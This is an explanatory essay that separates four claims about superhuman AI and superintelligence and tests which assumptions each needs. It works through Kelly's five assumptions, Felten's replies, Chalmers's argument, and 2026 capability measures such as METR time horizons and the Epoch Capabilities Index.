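# Assumptions behind arguments for a rapid arrival of superhuman intelligence, and which of them are needed

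## What the arguments conclude, and how to tell whether an assumption is needed

Since the middle of the twentieth century, people have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will overtake human intelligence and then, fairly soon afterwards, go far beyond it. Critics answer that these arguments depend on doubtful assumptions, for instance that intelligence is a single quantity or that it can grow forever. The arguments have several conclusions, which do not all rest on the same assumptions, so how much a criticism weakens an argument depends on which conclusion is being considered.

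The best-known version comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 text of Good's, and before that to Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

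Good's short passage leaves a repeated step implicit, which the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build machine A, the best machine they can design. If A is a better designer than people are, then A's best design, B, should beat the best that people can design, which was A. B should then be a better designer than A, so B's best design should beat B, and so on. Chalmers also made explicit the condition that each machine has to do what it is capable of doing.

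This chain doesn't establish how much better B is than A, or how long B takes to arrive. Machines could improve at every step and still never reach a given level, just as the series 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ keeps rising but never reaches 2. Good had opinions on both matters, but they aren't part of the argument. Good thought that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, then "at double the cost" the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. None did, which counts against Good's forecast but hardly at all against the step from a better designer to a better machine.

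### Terms

Two levels of ability matter most. *Superhuman AI* is AI more capable than the most capable human across nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers calls roughly this level "AI+". *Superintelligence*, or "AI++", is AI far more capable than the most capable human. Chalmers suggests that "far" means a gap at least as wide as the one between a mouse and the cleverest person. Good's ultraintelligent machine is closer to superintelligence than to superhuman AI, although his argument uses only the fact that the machine is a better designer than humans are.

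Definitions of superintelligence differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares superintelligence with organisations instead of individuals. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. A machine could be well ahead of every living person and still fall short of that, so two forecasters who both write "superintelligence by 2035" may be predicting quite different things.

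*Takeoff* is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. An *intelligence explosion* is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement.

Recursive self-improvement does not imply an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In the podcast clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, the AI researcher François Chollet calls recursive improvement "a real thing" but says that it typically does not explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

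### Four conclusions

With these terms it is possible to separate four claims that often travel together:

1. Superhuman AI will exist.
2. It will exist soon.
3. Superintelligence will follow it quickly.
4. Capability will grow without limit.

All four arguments include a proviso, which Chalmers writes as "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems: a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. So a nuclear war or an effective ban on the research would not refute the arguments.

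Chalmers's position in 2010 shows that someone can expect superhuman AI without expecting it soon. He gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100 and thought superhuman AI would follow, but he would have been surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has more recently expressed doubt that superhuman AI will come soon. Asked in February 2026 about the near-term arrival of superintelligence, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his own lifetime, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports. LeCun regards large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, but his company has raised over $1 billion for a different approach, according to Brown University (2026). Even a correct objection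 to one approach does not rule out the others.

One can grant that superhuman AI is coming soon and still deny that superintelligence will follow quickly. The philosopher David Thorstad comes close to this position in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may come meaningfully close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow, a sustained acceleration through many orders of magnitude. His concession stops short of superhuman AI, though a reader could extend it that far without weakening his main objection. One can also suspend judgement about what follows. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that self-improvement may take off but holds that nobody knows how far or how fast it would go.

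Most people who expect superintelligence seem to deny that growth would be unlimited. Chalmers thinks the laws of physics impose limits, probably well above human processing. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes a real system would reach infinity. Even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

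However, someone can consistently accept a later one of these four claims and reject an earlier one. For example, they might expect the first superhuman AI to be two centuries away but think that superintelligence will follow a year after it.

### Three senses of "singularity"

Much of the confusion between these claims comes from the word "singularity", which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced into this debate in 1983. Chalmers distinguishes three senses that the word has since acquired.

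A singularity in the loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Predicting this does not commit someone to any of the four conclusions, because technologies other than AI could cause it. A singularity in the core sense, which Chalmers adopts, is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism of machines designing better machines. This corresponds to the claim that superintelligence will follow superhuman AI quickly, which presupposes that superhuman AI will exist but leaves the date open. A singularity in the strict sense, borrowed from mathematics and physics, is speed and intelligence going to infinity. This requires growth that not only has no limit but also passes every finite level by a particular date.

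A proof that nothing physical can become infinite would rule out the strict singularity but not the core one. Genewein and colleagues note that people now commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, even one without a mathematical singularity.

### What "rapid" has meant

The meanings of "soon" and "quickly" vary just as much. Chalmers says that human-level AI will come "before long", which he defines as within centuries, and that each later stage will come "soon after", which he defines as within decades. He chose these figures to be conservative and adds that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later stages. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. According to Thorstad, Bostrom argues that a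 fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely. The quick transition that Chalmers defends could therefore be a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

Both authors measure the time between two levels of ability, whereas a newer definition measures the pace of progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. This definition doesn't specify how far superintelligence is from human-level AI. If the distance is fifty years of progress at today's rate, and automated research makes progress ten times faster, takeoff lasts five years, which is moderate by Bostrom's standard. If the distance is five hundred years, takeoff lasts fifty years, which Bostrom would have to call slow even though Chan and colleagues could still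 call it an intelligence explosion.

Another usage concerns technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes decades of scientific and technological development happening in years or months once AI can do the work of human researchers. This is a further claim, because a very capable AI still has to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulation. Chan and colleagues allow that, because of these delays, even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much.

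### Three shapes of growth

Arguments about pace often depend on the shape of a curve. Small numbers are enough to show the shapes that matter. Suppose some measure of capability starts at 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3½ | 3¾ | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 16 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no finite value |

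Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, here by 2. In hyperbolic growth the percentage gain keeps rising, here from 33% in the first year to 50% in the second and 100% in the third. The first doubling takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never add up to more than 4 years, so the series passes every finite level before the end of year 4.

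The schedule of doublings in the bottom row comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If human-level AIs took over the work of designing the chips, each doubling of speed would also double the speed of the designers, and so halve the wait for the next doubling. Ord's name for any growth that would pass every finite level before some finite date is singular growth, and hyperbolic growth is one kind of it. (Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without being singular.)

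For most of the table, the hyperbolic row is behind the other two. It catches up with the linear row in year 3 and passes the exponential row only after year 3½. A few early data points are therefore a poor guide to which curve a process is following.

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, where going from 1 to 2 is the same rate as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, where it is the same rate as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. It can also be less dramatic than people expect, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes about twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

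Any of these curves can fit for a while and then stop fitting. Thorstad's example is world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. AI capability could likewise grow hyperbolically from human level to superintelligence and then level off, which would be a quick takeoff without unlimited growth. Growth in the linear row has no upper limit but is never quick.

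### Testing a premise

A premise is *needed* for a conclusion if removing it leaves no available argument that supports the conclusion. Chalmers similarly says that writing speculative arguments as numbered premises lets readers see exactly what an opponent has to deny and what follows from denying it.

Chalmers gives more than one argument that human-level AI, a step on the way to superhuman AI, will exist. One is based on brain emulation and has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be human-level AI. Together these premises are sufficient for the conclusion, but if brains turn out to be too intricate to copy, the second premise is false and the argument fails. Another argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who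 have foresight, should be able to produce it too. So neither the emulation premise nor the evolution premise is needed for the conclusion, but a critic who wants to remove the support for it has to defeat both arguments and any others on offer.

All four conclusions need the premise that a system can be more capable than the most capable human. If people were already at the limit of what anything can do, including how fast it can be done, superhuman AI would be impossible, and the other three conclusions would fail along with the first.

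Other premises only support a faster arrival. To support "soon after", Chalmers adds that superhuman systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. Without this premise, the chain of better and better designers still leads to superintelligence, but there is one less reason to expect it within decades. The third conclusion includes "quickly", so it then matters whether other reasons for speed remain. One is that large numbers of AI researchers could make up for a lack of individual speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer would have enough computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

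The test can mislead if we apply it only to the strongest version of a premise, because a weaker version is often enough to support the conclusion. Chalmers points out that Good's argument needs only a limited series of steps in which a machine designs a significantly better one, not an endless series. Perhaps a hundred steps would be enough, provided that together they add up to superintelligence. Showing that the improvements must eventually stop refutes the claim that capability will grow without limit. But to undermine the claim that superintelligence will follow quickly, a critic has to show that the improvements stop or become very slow before that series is complete.

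## Kevin Kelly's five assumptions and the reply that AI only has to outperform us

Critics often attack the assumptions behind superhuman AI as a group, without asking which conclusion each one supports. One widely shared list comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the magazine *Wired*. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, names five assumptions that he finds behind the expectation of superhuman AI "arising soon". He thinks that no evidence supports any of them, and he sets five claims of his own against them. (The essay also appears on his website, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.)

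| | Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| 2 | People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI will not be either |
| 3 | People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials |
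| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| 5 | Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The first assumption and Kelly's reply to it don't match, because how many dimensions intelligence has is a different question from how fast AI is improving. Kelly denies exponential progress only much later in the essay, when he discusses limits.

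### What the reply establishes

The computer scientist Ed Felten soon answered on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, he points out that superintelligence could exist even if all five assumptions were false and all five counter-claims true, because "it only needs to outperform us". By "superintelligence" he means any machine that surpasses people, which is closer to what this discussion calls superhuman AI. He does reject half of one counter-claim, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because one baseball player can be better than another at every part of the game.

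Felten argues that superhuman AI does not depend on Kelly's five assumptions, so refuting them does not refute superhuman AI. This reply works against the counter-claims as Kelly lists them. Elsewhere in the essay, though, Kelly asks why humans could not already be at the maximum of intelligence. If they were, nothing could outperform them and Felten's reply would fail. Kelly only raises this as a question and gives no evidence that humans are at the maximum.

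Kelly and Felten hardly disagree about whether superhuman AI is possible. Kelly ends by conceding that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", though he thinks it highly unlikely. Felten thinks machines will almost certainly surpass human intelligence eventually, and quite possibly within our lifetimes. But his reply gives no argument for moving from "could" to "almost certain". For that, he would need a positive case, such as Chalmers's arguments from brain emulation and from evolution.

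The reply also doesn't establish when AI will outperform us, although Kelly's list was explicitly about superhuman AI arriving soon. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one aspect of intelligence after another, and notes that this had been happening for years. If he is right, there may be no particular day when AI becomes superhuman.

Felten is closer to Kelly than the reply suggests about what happens after AI outperforms us. He accepts that superhuman AI will exist but doubts that superintelligence would follow it quickly. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of a series of posts from January 2018, he calls himself a "Singularity skeptic". The second post gives a reason from computer chess. Over more than thirty years, computing capacity and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the playing strength of the best programs rose only linearly.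 Designing machines might be similar. Suppose that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. After a long time T, its intelligence will have grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than linear, so the machine would improve itself without an intelligence explosion. Felten finds diminishing returns of this kind very plausible but doesn't claim to know that they hold.

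### Is AI improving exponentially, and does it have to be?

Kelly defines exponential growth to mean that AI "doubles in power on some regular interval". In 2017 he found "zero evidence" of this on any measure. He argued that the exponential growth was in the input, the resources that people devote to AI. He asked several AI experts for evidence to the contrary, including Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts rely heavily on exponential trends.

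Kurzweil answered that AI advances through a hierarchy of levels, and that each additional level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Because both do improve exponentially, he argued, AI gains levels at a linear pace. He added that AI was not many levels away from what the neocortex can do, so his date of 2029 "continues to look comfortable".

If, for example, each level takes ten times as much input as the last, and the input grows tenfold every two years, then AI gains one level every two years. If the input instead grew by a fixed amount each year, each level would take ten times as long as the one before, and progress would soon seem to stop. Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on the inputs growing exponentially for as long as there are levels left to reach.

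Kelly took the answer as a concession, "almost the opposite" of the assumption that intelligence is exploding. He was right that Kurzweil had conceded exponential growth in the output, but Kurzweil kept the date. A steady rate of progress is enough to cross any fixed level, in a time equal to the remaining distance divided by the rate. Chess is again the obvious example. According to Felten's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. That linear progress took them past every human player.

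Exponential progress might still matter to the date. To see how much, we need to know what has happened since 2017.

The *time horizon* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, comes closest to the measure Kelly asked for. METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR extended the set of tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year.

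This is a doubling at a regular interval, so Kelly's denial no longer holds for every measure. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time as well, and the check could not rule this out.

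An AI that can do tasks ten times longer is not necessarily ten times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

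Progress follows a straight line on a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining scores on many benchmarks. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. From then on, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. The rate for models without this ability had been 6 points a year.

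The same progress can look exponential or linear, depending on the scale. When Epoch AI tested for an acceleration in April 2026, it took the logarithm of METR's time horizons because this makes their growth roughly linear. Anyone can instead exponentiate the index and get an exponential. Felten observed that this is possible for any improving measure, so what matters is which scale is natural. He chose Elo for chess, partly because the US Chess Federation already used it to sort players into classes of equal width. Nobody has an equally good reason to prefer one scale for intelligence in general. Until someone does, the claim that AI as a whole is improving exponentially is underspecified rather than false.

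It is easier to say whether progress on a given scale has sped up, and in late 2026 it seems to have. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gives about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is about five months ahead of the line and at the top of the interval. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The record rose by 14 points between September 2024 and October 2025, and by 24 points over the next thirteen months or so, up to Fable 5.2. This comparison somewhat overstates the speedup, because the October 2025 record was two points below the trend.

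METR found something similar at Anthropic, estimating that the company's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). For capabilities more broadly, the estimate is about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

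The second conclusion, that superhuman AI will exist soon, requires progress fast enough to cover the remaining distance, but that progress doesn't have to be exponential. Suppose the human level is 42 points above today's best score. (This figure is arbitrary, because it is unclear where the best humans would fall on a scale built for comparing AI models.) AI would reach that level in three years at 14 points a year, in seven years at 6 points a year, and in a year and a half at 28. All of these are soon if "soon" means "within decades".

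### Must AI be general-purpose in the way people are?

Kelly has two arguments against general-purpose AI. The first is that human intelligence isn't general either. It evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and it occupies only a corner of the space of possible minds. The second is that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as specialised machines do. Kelly supports this with an analogy to physical machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running speed, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

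If the first argument is right, superhuman AI is easier to build. To outperform people at human intellectual work, a machine would only have to cover the narrow range of abilities that people have.

The second argument compares general AI with specialised AI, but the relevant comparison is with people. If skill at a task depends on the resources devoted to it, a specialised system that puts 100 units into one task would outperform a general system that spreads 1,000 units evenly over fifty tasks, 20 for each. But if the best human performance corresponds to 15 units, the general system would still beat the best human at all fifty. The trade-off between breadth and skill limits what a system can do with a given amount of resources, and AI developers need not limit themselves to the resources of a human brain.

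In 2017 this was largely hypothetical. In January 2018, Felten was still planning a post about a world where "task-specific AI is all we have" (Freedom to Tinker, 2018). Claude Fable 5.2 has since solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had the same model attempt to hack some hardware, start a profitable business, reconstruct a notoriously hard humanities class and do original academic research. Human specialists had not solved those physics problems, so Kelly's claim that a generalist must do "none of them very well" is no longer credible.

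Mollick called the model "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and the abilities of AI models are indeed uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a complex board game at which models struggled to learn from experience.

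These failures count against the claim that AI is already superhuman across nearly all intellectual work, but they probably don't lend much support to Kelly's trade-off. Newsroom America repeats MIT Technology Review's explanation that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. A specialised system that only chose research directions would face the same difficulty, so the weakness seems to come from the kind of task rather than the breadth of the model.

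Superhuman AI still needs some breadth, because by definition it covers nearly all intellectual work. A thousand separate systems that each excel at only one task would not obviously qualify. But its breadth doesn't have to resemble that of a human mind. Felten left open whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of different capabilities, and a bundle would be enough if its parts can work together. A general model that hands chess positions to a chess program has, for practical purposes, the abilities of both. The analogy with industrial machines is weaker here, because connecting two programs is much easier than combining a crane with a racing car.

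### Must silicon reproduce human thinking?

The third assumption draws support from the theory of computation. In the version Kelly discusses, all computation is equivalent given unlimited memory and time. If thinking is computation, a silicon computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. Kelly objects that no real computer has unlimited memory or time. Two systems made of very different materials may reach the same answers, but not equally fast, and in practice survival can depend on speed.

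The objection is sound but limited. If a simulation of a brain ran a thousand times slower than the brain, a day's work would take it almost three years. Kelly infers that very human-like thought can only run on very human-like tissue. He argues that this would be expensive, and that the closer the tissue came to a real brain, the more sensible it would be to make a human in nine months instead. He adds that people think with their whole bodies, including the gut's nervous system, so copying only the brain would leave something out.

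All of this concerns brain emulation, which is only one route to superhuman AI, and gives some reason to doubt that emulation will be quick or cheap. The strength of that reason is unclear because Kelly does not estimate how slow or costly an emulation would be, and faster hardware would shorten the delay.

Most AI does not take this route. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, but it would be extremely slow if it had to simulate the neurons of someone doing multiplication. Copying the process that led to a result can take far more computation than matching the result. Kelly himself points out that people learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying unknown in biology. He expects silicon to produce minds that are complex and unlike ours, and regards the difference as AI's chief asset. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a misleading name for such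 minds, but if they also do the work better, that is a dispute about a label. Felten, in a comment under *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, says he defines intelligence by behaviour and not by a system's internal workings, and the definition of superhuman AI does the same.

The argument about materials would rule out superhuman AI only if large parts of intellectual work had no fast method except the brain's own. Kelly doesn't name any work of this kind. The best candidates are perhaps tasks where human reactions set the standard, such as judging whether a joke will be funny, but a machine can learn a good deal about those reactions from records of past ones.

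Cost has not been the kind of obstacle Kelly describes either. Mowshowitz lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $40 per million tokens of output. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, so $40 buys several hundred thousand words. Long tasks can use many tokens, and the price of using a model is not the cost of developing it. Still, current models are often much cheaper than an expert for work they can do.

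Only a weaker form of the third assumption is still needed, namely that people can build some machine that matches human results at a usable speed and cost. The claim that superhuman AI will exist does not require silicon, since a machine made of grown neurons would count. Silicon matters more for the claim that such AI will exist soon, because the industry already knows how to make silicon chips in quantity.

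### Where each assumption is needed

The fourth assumption, limitless intelligence, is needed in full only for the claim that capability will grow without limit. None of the four conclusions needs the fifth assumption, which is about what a superintelligence could achieve once it existed. (Kelly's supporting argument, that thinking cannot replace experiments, does bear on how quickly superintelligence could follow.)

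In the table, "weaker" means that the conclusion needs only the claim in the last column. Unlimited growth does not require breadth, since it could in principle happen in only a few abilities.

| Kelly's assumption | Superhuman AI will exist | It will exist soon | Superintelligence will follow quickly | Capability will grow without limit | Weaker claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is already improving exponentially | Not needed | Weaker | Not needed | Not needed | AI improves fast enough to cover the remaining distance |
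| 2. AI will be general-purpose like us | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Not needed | AI covers nearly all intellectual work, as one system or several working together |
| 3. People can make human intelligence in silicon | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Some machine matches human results at a usable speed and cost |
| 4. Intelligence can expand without limit | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Needed | The limit lies above people, and far above them for superintelligence |
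| 5. Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | None |

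## Whether intelligence must be a single quantity

Kevin Kelly objects that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If he were right, arguments for the rapid arrival of superhuman AI would fail, because nobody could say what superhuman AI is. Kelly thinks people picture intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans higher up and AI about to climb past them. But nobody has evidence for ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla this way. A squirrel, though dim in other ways, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Google's memory is also far beyond ours, but we don't call Google superhuman, because we do many things better.

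Chalmers admits that his original argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare systems by it, which Kelly denies. For people, one candidate for this quantity is *g*, a general factor that many psychologists believe in and that correlates with many mental abilities, though some critics regard it as a statistical artefact. Even if *g* is real, correlations that hold among people may not hold among machines. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head is probably good at other mathematics, but a calculator can do the same multiplication without being good at the rest.

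If intelligence were a single quantity, we could say which of two systems is more intelligent and by how much. Claims that AI will surpass people require only some kind of ranking, but claims about exponential growth also require a measure of how far apart systems are.

### Better at everything

Felten's reply to Kelly explains how one agent can be more intelligent than another even if intelligence is not a single quantity. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Felten observes that every major-league centre fielder is far better than he is at all of these. Each is therefore a better centre fielder than Felten, however much throwing counts relative to running. In the same way, an AI better than people in every dimension of intelligence would be more intelligent than people.

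A reader objected in the comments that we know the component skills of centre fielding much better than we know the components of intelligence. This is a fair point about hidden mental components, but the definition of superhuman AI refers only to intellectual work, so the list can consist of tasks such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses and drafting contracts. People will disagree about which tasks belong on the list, but they can check performance on each one.

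Superiority on every item is a demanding standard. If two systems are about equally strong overall and have ten unrelated abilities, the chance that a given one leads on all ten is one in 1,024. Leading on every ability becomes likely only when the overall gap is very large or the abilities tend to rise together, and both conditions hold for Felten and the professionals.

### Ahead on most tasks, behind on a few

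Felten's reply doesn't settle how to rank an AI that leads humans on most abilities and trails on the rest. Suppose the best humans score 60 on each of three abilities, while an AI scores 90, 90 and 20. With equal weights the AI is ahead, averaging 67, but the humans are ahead if the third ability counts for more than three sevenths of the total. Kelly is right about such cases, because there is no answer until someone chooses the weights.

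The definition of superhuman AI requires superiority across "nearly all" intellectual work, so we don't have to weight different abilities. But whether an AI meets the definition then depends on how finely we divide the work. An AI that can't interpret images fails at one task, or at fifty if X-rays, maps and circuit diagrams each count separately. "Superhuman" is therefore vague near the borderline, as most useful words are, but an AI that outperformed humans on 98% of the tasks on any reasonable list would clearly qualify.

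The later conclusions depend more on which tasks the AI is bad at than on how many. An AI that surpassed every scientist at everything except judging perfumes could still transform research. If its one weakness were instead telling promising ideas from unpromising ones, it would need people at a crucial step.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers responds to the objection by replacing intelligence in the argument with two specific capacities. *G* is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. *H* is a capacity that we care about. His example of *G* is programming ability, and *H* could be scientific ability.

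1. Give the best human programmers a score of 100, and suppose that they can build a system that scores 110.
2. Suppose also that a gain in programming ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the programming ability of the best system one can build. (This is a version of what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis.) The new system is 10% better than its makers, so its best product scores at least 10% more than theirs, which is 121.
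3. The same reasoning gives 133, then 146, and so on. The 49th system is more than a hundred times as good as the human programmers.
4. Suppose finally that a system with enough programming ability will have any given level of scientific ability. Then scientific ability will pass every level as well.

As before, all this assumes that nothing stops the systems from using their capacities, and a limited number of rounds is enough.

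The fourth step links the capacities, and Chalmers requires only a surprisingly weak link. He defines two kinds. *G strictly tracks H* if, whenever one system has more *G* than another, the ratio of their *H* scores is at least as large as the ratio of their *G* scores. *G loosely tracks H* if, for every level of *H*, some level of *G* guarantees it. The second step needs strict tracking between a system's programming ability and that of the best system it can build, but the link to science needs only loose tracking.

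This is enough to show that scientific ability will eventually explode, but not that it will do so quickly. The table compares three invented links between programming ability and scientific ability. Both are measured as multiples of the human level, and programming ability grows by 10% per round.

| Link from programming to science | Science when programming is 10× human | 100× | 1,000× | Rounds until science is 100× human |
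|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 49 |
| Logarithmic | 2 | 3 | 4 | about 2,400 |
| Capped at 3 | 2.5 | 2.94 | 2.99 | never |

If each round takes a month, the proportional link produces a scientific superintelligence in about four years and the logarithmic link in two centuries, although both satisfy Chalmers's condition. With the capped link, programming ability explodes but scientific ability stays below three times the human level. Chalmers calls this kind of failure a correlation obstacle. He considers it an open question how strong such correlations are, but suspects enough of them hold to make an explosion interesting.

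He has two replies to the worry. First, the link only has to hold for some type of system that can keep producing its own kind, not for every possible AI. Second, *G* doesn't have to bring *H* directly, because it can bring the ability to build systems that have *H*. For example, skill at programming was enough for people to write chess programs that played far better than they could. This second reply is weaker for science than for chess. Chess programmers could let two versions play each other and keep the winner, but a programmer who wants to build a better scientist has no test that is as quick or as clear.

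The weakness may also affect the second step. If building a better AI takes good judgement about research as well as good code, programming ability alone won't amplify itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents help the company's researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as coding and experimentation. Chalmers allows for two capacities that amplify each other, as long as high levels of both lead to higher levels of each. But then an AI with only one of them cannot start the process.

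### How uneven AI is in 2026

There is now good evidence about how AI's abilities vary across tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The paper appeared within days of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its opening paragraph refers to that proof.

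The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had got it wrong, and a family only if at least three out of four people had solved the original. Each model then answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

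Nobody gave people the 16-answer test, so the lower figure does not show that models fail to match them. On single tries at the original questions, people were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were random at that rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five. The researchers also selected questions that had caused failures, so models fail on them more often than on easy tasks in general.

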